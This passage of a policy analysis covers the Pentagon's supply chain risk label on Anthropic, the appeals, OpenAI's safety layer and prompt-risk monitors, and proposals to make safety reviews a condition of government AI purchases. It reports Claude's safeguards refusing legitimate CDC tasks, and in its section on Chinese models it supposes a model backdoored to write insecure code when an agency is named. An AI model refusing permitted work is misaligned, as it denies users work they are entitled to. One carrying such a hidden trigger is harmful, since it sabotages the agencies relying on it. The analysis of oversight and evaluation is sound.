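Their argument starts from the verbs in the 2018 definition. They took "manipulate" to mean skilfully operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it, so neither word requires bad intent. As CCIA quotes the opinion, the test is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it." On this reading, a supplier that controls what its model will do for the military can be a supply chain risk even if its reasons are honest.

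The majority relied on Claude's behaviour as evidence. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the court's finding that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. The Pentagon and Anthropic had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation overseas. The majority held that it was for the President and the secretary to decide how to balance such risks.

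The best-documented refusals happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian agency that was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. These refusals show that a safeguard can interfere with legitimate work, but they are weaker evidence about the version Anthropic built for national security users.

The majority also rejected the free speech claim. In its view, the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company supported AI regulation. The judges thought Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond.

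Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had written the law against "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that under the majority's definition, a contractor willing and able to enforce limits that the Pentagon finds unreasonable is "not only a risk but a certainty". For example, if a company sold the army digital maps under a licence that forbade using them to aim weapons, the majority's reading would let the secretary treat that licence as a supply chain risk if he judged it dangerous enough. Henderson's reading would require something like hidden code in the maps.

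The wording gives each side some support. Congress put "maliciously" before only one of the verbs, which suggests that the others need no malice. But "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with "sabotage", and courts often interpret a general word by the words around it. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. Henderson's reading seems better, because few people would call an openly stated contract term a manipulation of the product.

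### Appeals

Because the two laws define the risk differently, both rulings on the definitions could stand. The courts' rulings on free speech and fair notice are harder to reconcile.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The full court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would take the case. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed decisions that favoured the executive.

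The government appealed against Lin's March order, but both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* expected an appeal against the August ruling as well.

### What an army needs from a supplier

Suppose a warship uses Juniper, the invented model from earlier sections, to direct its guns, and 30 armed boats approach at 40 knots. If an officer needs ten seconds to approve each shot, approving one shot at each boat takes five minutes, and the boats travel about six kilometres in that time. Automatic fire would be faster, but if the contract forbids lethal autonomous warfare, the captain has to wonder whether the ban covers it and whether the developer might withdraw its next model if the ship uses it.

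In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, argues that no commander should have to think about a supplier's terms at a critical moment. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of essential AI reserving control over lawful military uses. Thayer argues that voters can remove a president who misuses a weapon, but cannot remove Anthropic's management.

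The Pentagon also had some reason to worry about how the limits would work in practice. Michael recalled that in a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders said the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. An Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in one operation, although Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection. In Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), the government's lawyer describes a "very real prospect of new red lines". A buyer that accepts the current limits may face new ones after it depends on the product.

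### What a supplier may refuse

Anthropic's strongest argument is that it knows its product's faults better than the customer does. Amodei told the Pentagon that the limits came from what the company had learned about its models' failures, and that it was not second-guessing military expertise. If Juniper misidentifies 1% of vessels and examines 2,000 fishing boats in a month, it will mistake 20 of them for enemies. A manufacturer that knew this and sold the system to fire automatically would share the blame for attacks on those boats.

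Amodei argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that Congress did not foresee when it wrote the existing laws. This objection to surveillance applies even if the model is reliable, and the laws fall further behind as the models improve.

A Pentagon spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans and didn't want weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD. If so, Anthropic's two limits would have ruled out little that the department wanted to do. The Pentagon could reply that the problem was letting a company interpret them. For example, Anthropic might consider a query about a few thousand phone records to be mass surveillance when an officer considers it an ordinary investigation.

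Both arguments are good reasons for the two sides to part, but they don't justify punishing Anthropic for refusing or for explaining its refusal in public. A military that can't accept the limits should buy another model, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help with the switch. The government's best reason for going further than switching models was that Claude could still reach government systems through subcontractors. Lin noted that Michael didn't mention this problem in his memo, and that the ordinary rules for excluding contractors already cover many subcontracts.

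### OpenAI's "safety layer"

Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, and that they had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power". OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon just as the break with Anthropic became public. Hegseth's January directive applied to every contract for AI services, so new suppliers would normally have had to accept "any lawful use".

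OpenAI's deal reportedly included a "safety layer". In an internal memo that The Information published, Amodei called this "safety theater" and accused both OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about it. He was criticising a rival that had just won business at Anthropic's expense. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California did not have to decide whether he was right, and its order does not cover how the layer works or whether OpenAI's contract contains any written prohibitions on use.

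A safety layer could be much stronger than Anthropic's limits or much weaker. If it can block requests, it can stop a forbidden use before it happens, which a contract clause cannot do. But it could also block a request in the middle of an operation, which the Pentagon said it feared from Anthropic. If it only keeps records, it restricts very little. The military version of Claude had a monitor of this weaker kind, which gave each prompt a risk score but couldn't change how the model behaved. Anthropic couldn't see the scores.

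Employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google filed, in their personal capacities, a brief supporting the company, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### Lost customers and stop-work orders

Civilian agencies began dropping Claude within hours of Trump's post. GSA removed it from USAi, the shared federal platform, and the Treasury and the State Department cut ties with Anthropic. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which had helped Anthropic build its filter for nuclear weapons questions, sent the company stop-work orders. GSA restored Claude on 3 April, after Lin's first ruling.

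The Pentagon's exclusion under the 2018 Act stayed in force. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the department began removing Claude from its systems and barred other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor. Contractors kept more freedom than Hegseth's post had suggested. The government told Lin that the section 3252 designation did not stop them from using Claude in work for other customers, or even as a general tool for writing software for a Pentagon system.

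More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. One partner, which had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year, switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue and valuation had risen since then. Lin gave this little weight because the increases came after the court had blocked most of the measures.

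Meanwhile, other officials wanted more of Anthropic's technology. By mid-April, the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Claude Mythos Preview, according to news reports that Lin cites. This is hard to reconcile with a belief that Anthropic might sabotage its own models. It also shows how difficult it is to exclude a supplier that has just released one of the strongest hacking models. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls under a different law to cut off two newer Anthropic models.

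Other contractors worry more about future cases. CCIA argues that the D.C. Circuit has turned a law against foreign spying into a way for the government to pressure its suppliers. CCIA's members sell technology to the government, and it supported Anthropic in court, so it has an interest in a narrow reading of the law. But Henderson, who has no such interest, identified the same problem. Most software licences limit what customers may do, and a supplier can't easily tell which limits a future secretary will find unreasonable.

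The worry applies especially to AI safety. California, New York and Illinois require safety frameworks that may commit a developer to restricting a dangerous model. Under the majority's reading, the Pentagon could treat such a restriction as a supply chain risk. The Pentagon would still have to find a danger to national security, but the majority was willing to defer to its judgment on that.

### The price of saying no

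Government buyers can use purchasing rules for whatever aims they have. GSA used its buying power in the 1960s to get safer cars, while Hegseth used the Pentagon's to remove limits that Anthropic considered necessary for safety.

The Pentagon got most of what it wanted through ordinary bargaining, since Anthropic gave up all but two of its restrictions before anyone threatened it. Anthropic could refuse to drop the last two because it had plenty of other customers. For example, a developer that earns $5 billion a year, $50 million of it from the Pentagon, would lose 1% of its revenue by refusing. A small firm that earns $8 million of its $10 million from the Pentagon would lose 80%, and would probably sign.

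The designation was meant to change that calculation for large companies too. Anthropic's agreement was worth at most $100 million a year. If "several billion" means at least $2 billion, the government's measures could have cost the company at least 20 times as much as losing the agreement. Much of that potential loss came from Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, which the government no longer defends. But if the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, a developer that wants to keep a safety limit will still have to consider the business it could lose with all other defence contractors.

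## Making a safety review a condition of sale

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to cut off Anthropic unless the company gave up its limits on military use. A government could use the same threat for the opposite purpose, by refusing to buy from a developer until evaluators had checked its models for dangerous abilities. GSA's October clause lets agencies test a model they have bought, but they can still buy one that nobody has tested.

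### The proposal of May 2026

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, proposed such a rule to President Trump in a letter dated 11 May, four weeks after AISI published its findings on Claude Mythos Preview. Brad Carson, the group's president, wanted the review to cover any developer that had spent at least $100 million on computing to train frontier models in the past 12 months, or that earned at least $500 million a year from AI. Affiliates' spending and earnings would count too, so a company couldn't avoid review by splitting itself up.

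Carson prefers thresholds in dollars to thresholds in training operations, because a system's abilities increasingly come from the tools and computing power around the model as well as from the model itself. Carson's thresholds would cover a start-up that spent $120 million on training but had no customers. Illinois's audit rule would not apply to that company because the rule depends on revenue.

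Reviewers would check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Carson also suggests testing whether models deceive their overseers, copy themselves or do AI research on their own. The testing centre at NIST would develop the methods and benchmarks, and at least advise on the reviews until Congress created a dedicated agency. Agencies would give contracts only to developers that had completed the evaluation before release and received "a greenlight for release".

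Suppose the centre finds that a new version of Juniper, the invented model from earlier sections, gives useful help with nerve agents. Juniper's developer could add safeguards and submit it again, or release it anyway and give up federal contracts. Carson leaves open who would approve a model, how long a review could take, and whether a software firm could still sell an agency a search tool that runs on an unreviewed version of Juniper. The last question could affect many purchases, because agencies often buy models through such firms.

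*How President Trump Can Ensure AI Serves Families and Communities*, an article on the conservative news site The Daily Signal, proposes a milder condition. Under its proposal, the White House budget office would require companies that want government contracts to take part in continuing safety testing and reporting. If taking part were enough, officials would have less power over what a company could release, but an agency could also buy a model that had done badly in the tests.

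The executive order of 2 June included neither idea and kept the government's review voluntary. In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) called for a regulator with binding standards and an emergency power to intervene, subject to prompt court review. The group seems to regard contracts as a first step. In May, Carson had urged Trump to work with Congress on a statute, because the next president could easily reverse an executive order.

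In Congress, the SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would have government evaluators or independent organisations check developers, which would reduce the need for a separate condition in contracts. The No Adversarial AI Act, a purchasing bill from 2025, deals with a model's origin instead of its safety. MeriTalk reported that it would bar agencies from using AI from companies such as China's DeepSeek unless Congress and the budget office approved. Any of these bills that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 will lapse when the new Congress takes over.

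### California's rules for AI vendors

California already sets conditions, mostly about disclosure, for companies that sell it AI. Under the California Department of General Services' *Chapter 2300* (2025), every written invitation to bid, whatever the contract's value, must tell bidders to notify the state if they will supply generative AI. Bidders must also notify the state if they will use it in work that materially affects a state system, the state's risk or the performance of the contract. The state may disqualify a bidder that fails to do so.

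When a bidder discloses AI, the buyer must get confirmation from the department's chief information officer before going ahead. The state can add special terms if it judges the risk moderate or high, and can reject the bid if it finds the risk unacceptable. Officials assess how the AI will be used, but nobody has to test the model itself. A tool for searching old maps would probably count as low risk even if the model inside it could help someone make a nerve agent.

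California used to require every bidder to tick yes or no to say whether it would use or offer generative AI, and then sign, on the California Department of General Services' *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Reporting and Factsheet* (2024). The department dropped the form the next year and made bidders responsible for notifying the state, according to its *Updated Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Procurement Requirements* (2025). This saved paperwork for the many suppliers that use no AI. But officials can later prove a signed "no" false, whereas silence could mean that the bidder uses no AI, considers its use immaterial or never read the notice. The California Department of Corrections and Rehabilitation evidently still saw a use for a form, because it revised its own *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Reporting and Factsheet* (2025) eight months after the state's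 rules changed.

Governor Gavin Newsom asked for stronger conditions in the State of California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026), signed on 30 March. The order gave officials 120 days to recommend new certifications in which vendors would "attest to and explain" their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and violations of civil rights. In May the California Department of General Services' *Meeting Recap* (2026) confirmed that the recommendations were due by the end of July. The law firm Akin Gump's analysis, *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026), notes that the order lacks the force of law and does not direct agencies to re-examine existing contracts.

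The order's list of harms is open-ended, but it doesn't mention weapons, hacking or loss of control. Vendors would also vouch for themselves, which worked badly when the Pentagon let defence suppliers do it.

Two other parts of the order concern which companies the state may buy from. Officials must recommend ways to stop state bodies from contracting with companies that a court has found to have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties. The state's chief information security officer must also review any new federal designation of a company as a supply chain risk. If the officer finds a designation improper, the state will issue guidance so that its departments can easily keep buying from that company, though the state can't restore the company's federal contracts. Newsom signed the order less than four weeks after the federal government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

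In September, California governor Gavin Newsom signed laws that set up a framework for independent verification organisations and a registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gives officials until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria these organisations must meet. It also calls for advice on placing them inside the largest developers' offices and having them verify the companies' safety frameworks. None of this is a purchasing rule yet, but a buyer can demand a certificate only if a competent body issues one, and California could have such bodies within a year or two.

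### Purchases that escape review

Officials can't review AI they don't know they are using. California's agencies report every year on their "high-risk" automated systems, which help make important decisions about people. In 2025 they reported none. A year later they reported six, including some they had failed to report the first time (Johnson, 2026, *California admits using high-risk AI*). The state runs these systems itself, so they should be easier to count than the models inside its suppliers' software.

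Cities have more freedom than state departments when they buy AI tools, but they get less help. The California Department of Technology's *New Statewide Integrated Technology IT Shared Services (SITeS) Contract Process* lets state and local bodies buy AI office tools through contracts the state has already negotiated. State departments under the governor must assess the risk first. They keep low-risk assessments in their own files, send the others to the technology department and must consult it about high-risk uses. The state only encourages cities and counties to do their own assessments.

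Shared contracts address San Antonio's shortage of market power on its own. A supplier that ignores a questionnaire from a town of 30,000 people has more reason to answer one from California. But the state would have to ask the safety questions when it negotiates the contract, because a small city that joins later has little power to add them. Under current rules, a city can order an AI assistant at the state's price without anyone assessing how the city will use it.

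Organisations can use some AI without buying it. Airbnb and DoorDash told congressional investigators that they had paid nothing to the Chinese developers whose open-weight models they use, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). A government contractor can also download a model for free, without leaving an invoice. California partly addresses this by requiring contractors to disclose the AI they use in their work and telling contract managers to watch for unreported AI. A manager who isn't a programmer would find unreported AI hard to spot.

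### How much leverage a buyer has

A supplier has a commercial reason to accept a condition if

P + V > C + L

where P is its profit from public sales, V is the extra profit from other customers who value the approval, C is the cost of compliance, and L is the profit it loses on sales elsewhere.

Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth up to $100 million a year. If 40% of that was profit, P would be $40 million. If a review cost $10 million a year in staff, documents and testing, the developer could lose up to $30 million of profit elsewhere before the contract stopped being worth it.

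The main loss would come from delay. Carson set no time limit, so this estimate uses the 30 days in the June order and assumes that the developer releases three models a year, each raising its revenue by 5%. With annual revenue of $30 billion, the developer would lose about $123 million in sales per release, which would reduce its profit over the year by about $148 million.

| Supplier | Profit from public sales (P) | Compliance (C) | Profit lost to delay (L) | Decision |
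|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer with $500 million revenue and one $100 million contract | $40 million | $10 million | $2.5 million | Accepts |
| Developer with $30 billion revenue and one $100 million contract | $40 million | $10 million | $148 million | Refuses, unless approval brings in $118 million of profit |
| Developer with $30 billion revenue and $1.1 billion of federal sales | $440 million | $10 million | $148 million | Accepts |
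| Small vendor with $5 million of public sales | $750,000 | $200,000 | None | Accepts |

The profit margins, costs and delays are guesses, but they show which suppliers a single contract can influence. On these figures, a $100 million contract is too small to influence a developer with more than about $6 billion in revenue. Anthropic is probably well above that, since it estimated that the government's measures against it could reduce its revenue by several billion dollars in 2026 alone. A single agency therefore has little leverage over the developers whose models most need a review.

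Federal AI contracts give the government much more leverage when combined. They totaled $3.3 billion in 2022, and Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (2026) reports significant growth. The $1.1 billion in the table is a third of the 2022 total, which is a high estimate for one developer's share because much of the money goes to consultants and software firms. Even so, the comparison is a good argument for one rule across all agencies.

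Shortening the delay would help as much as a bigger contract. If the reviewers worked alongside the developer's own final tests and caused no delay, L would be close to zero and the $30 billion developer would accept the condition for the Pentagon agreement alone. If approval also raised its total sales by 1%, through banks, hospitals and other cautious customers, the developer would earn about $120 million more in profit, just enough to make the condition worth accepting. Those customers would pay for the approval only if they trusted the reviewers, so a lenient review would give developers little incentive to accept.

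The small vendor in the last row earns $5 million of its $6 million revenue from public bodies and keeps 15% as profit. It would accept almost any condition it could afford, but would leave the market if the review cost $1 million a year. The firm can't change how Juniper behaves, and if Juniper's developer refuses a review, it can only switch to another model. The condition would then affect the developer through the loss of resellers. If 300 such firms each paid the developer $200,000 a year, it could lose $60 million in sales, more than half the value of the Pentagon agreement. To get this effect, the government would have to apply the condition to every product that contains a covered model, which Carson's letter does not clearly do.

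### Barring Chinese models

The calculation doesn't apply to an open-weight model that its developer gives away. Alibaba earns nothing when Airbnb runs its Qwen models, and would lose nothing if the US government told contractors to stop using them. Buyers therefore have no leverage over the developer, though they can still exclude the model.

Two Republican chairmen in the House of Representatives, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, called on 20 November 2026 for a ban on Chinese open-weight models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The recommendation is in a report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the committee on China. Senator Tom Cotton had asked for a similar ban for agencies and contractors in July, according to Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors*.

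The chairmen compare these models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Congress received warnings about that equipment in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Removing it later took years and cost taxpayers billions of dollars. Smalley (2026) reports that the chairmen expect the same problem with AI models if companies keep building on them (*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

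The committees' evidence on the burden of replacing Chinese models is mixed. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of them, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one that was embedded in a larger system could take six months. That is a real burden, but far smaller than replacing the equipment in a telephone network. Airbnb runs its versions of Qwen on servers in the United States, and the committees accept that this substantially reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China.

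The stronger argument for exclusion is that tests may miss a planted fault. A developer could train a model to write subtly insecure code whenever a prompt mentions a particular agency, and an evaluator who never used that name would see nothing wrong. Cotton wrote that auditing such models "produces limited assurances". He is right about the limits, and a buyer who can't test for something may reasonably ask who made the product. GLM-5.2's resistance to known hijacking attacks in the NIST centre's tests, for example, doesn't show whether its developer gave it hidden instructions.

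But a ban on a country's models is a crude substitute for a safety review. It would exclude a harmless Chinese translation model running on an offline computer, yet admit an American model with no safeguards. It would also give Chinese developers no reason to make their models safer, since the models would be banned however safe they were. The chairmen acknowledge that no American open-weight model yet matches the Chinese ones on both cost and quality, so until one does, American contractors would have to pay more or use a weaker model.

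Such a ban would also be hard to enforce. If a contractor's programmers use a coding tool built on a Chinese model to write software for an agency, it isn't clear whether that counts as using the model in federal contract work. A sensible version would start with the systems where a hidden fault could do the most damage. It would also exempt fully open models, as GSA's clause does from some of its conditions on foreign control.

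### Fewer bidders, higher prices and box-ticking

Any condition that costs money can drive suppliers away. In July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the phase of its cybersecurity programme that would have extended outside certification to more companies, because it feared the cost would push innovative companies out of defence work, according to the Coalition for Government Procurement's *Friday Flash* (2026). That programme covered tens of thousands of companies, many of them small. Under Carson's thresholds only a handful of developers would pay for reviews, so the main danger is less that small bidders drop out than that a leading developer refuses and agencies lose a model they have come to depend on.

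Requiring a safety review should raise prices only modestly. If five developers each spent $10 million a year on reviews and passed the full cost on to federal customers, the total of $50 million would be about 1.5% of what agencies spent on AI in 2022. Developers could also spread the cost over all their customers, who would benefit from the same tests.

A more serious problem is that reviews could become box-ticking. Five developers that each released three models a year would need 15 reviews a year. If the NIST centre spent its whole $10 million budget on these, it would have about $670,000 per review. That would pay for a set of hacking tests at the prices used earlier, but leave little for biology tests, studies with volunteers or reading a developer's records. Reviewers with too little time tend to check documents, and developers soon learn which ones the reviewers want.

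An agency that badly wants a model will press for a quick approval. The government could reduce that pressure by keeping the reviewers separate from the buyers and publishing the reviewers' results, so that a weak review would embarrass the people who signed it. Carson asks for audits by GAO, Congress's audit office, and for a public catalogue of methods and findings that leaves out trade secrets and dangerous details.

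### Conditions without a law

The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, objects on more basic grounds to making developers seek government approval, and would rather keep testing voluntary. It fears that a president who starts by asking for guardrails against cyberweapons could later ask why a model "disagrees with federal policy". Officials have already given strong grounds for this fear. GSA's drafts required neutrality on terms that nobody could define, and the Pentagon treated a company's safety limits as a security risk.

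A condition on contracts is especially open to this abuse because a president can impose it without a vote in Congress. A developer can refuse the condition and sell to everyone else, but one that wanted federal business would have to wait for a "greenlight for release" before releasing a model to anyone. Officials could therefore delay the model for the public as well as for the government.

Carson anticipated part of the problem and proposed barring officials from taking part in reviews of a developer's models while their agency is in a lawsuit or contract dispute with that developer. This rule would have excluded the Pentagon from any review of Claude in May 2026. The rule is good, but a president could adopt it and later drop it just as easily.

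Voluntary testing doesn't solve the problem either. In September, the White House kept new models from AISI simply by asking, and the framework for its own voluntary reviews is secret. A published condition of sale would at least let developers see what they had to do.

Congress could make the condition much safer by listing the dangers that reviewers may test for, setting a deadline for each review and letting developers appeal to a court. It could also require developers to complete the tests and publish the results, without requiring approval before release. An agency could then decline to buy a model that did badly on the tests, and would have to explain its decision if it bought one anyway.
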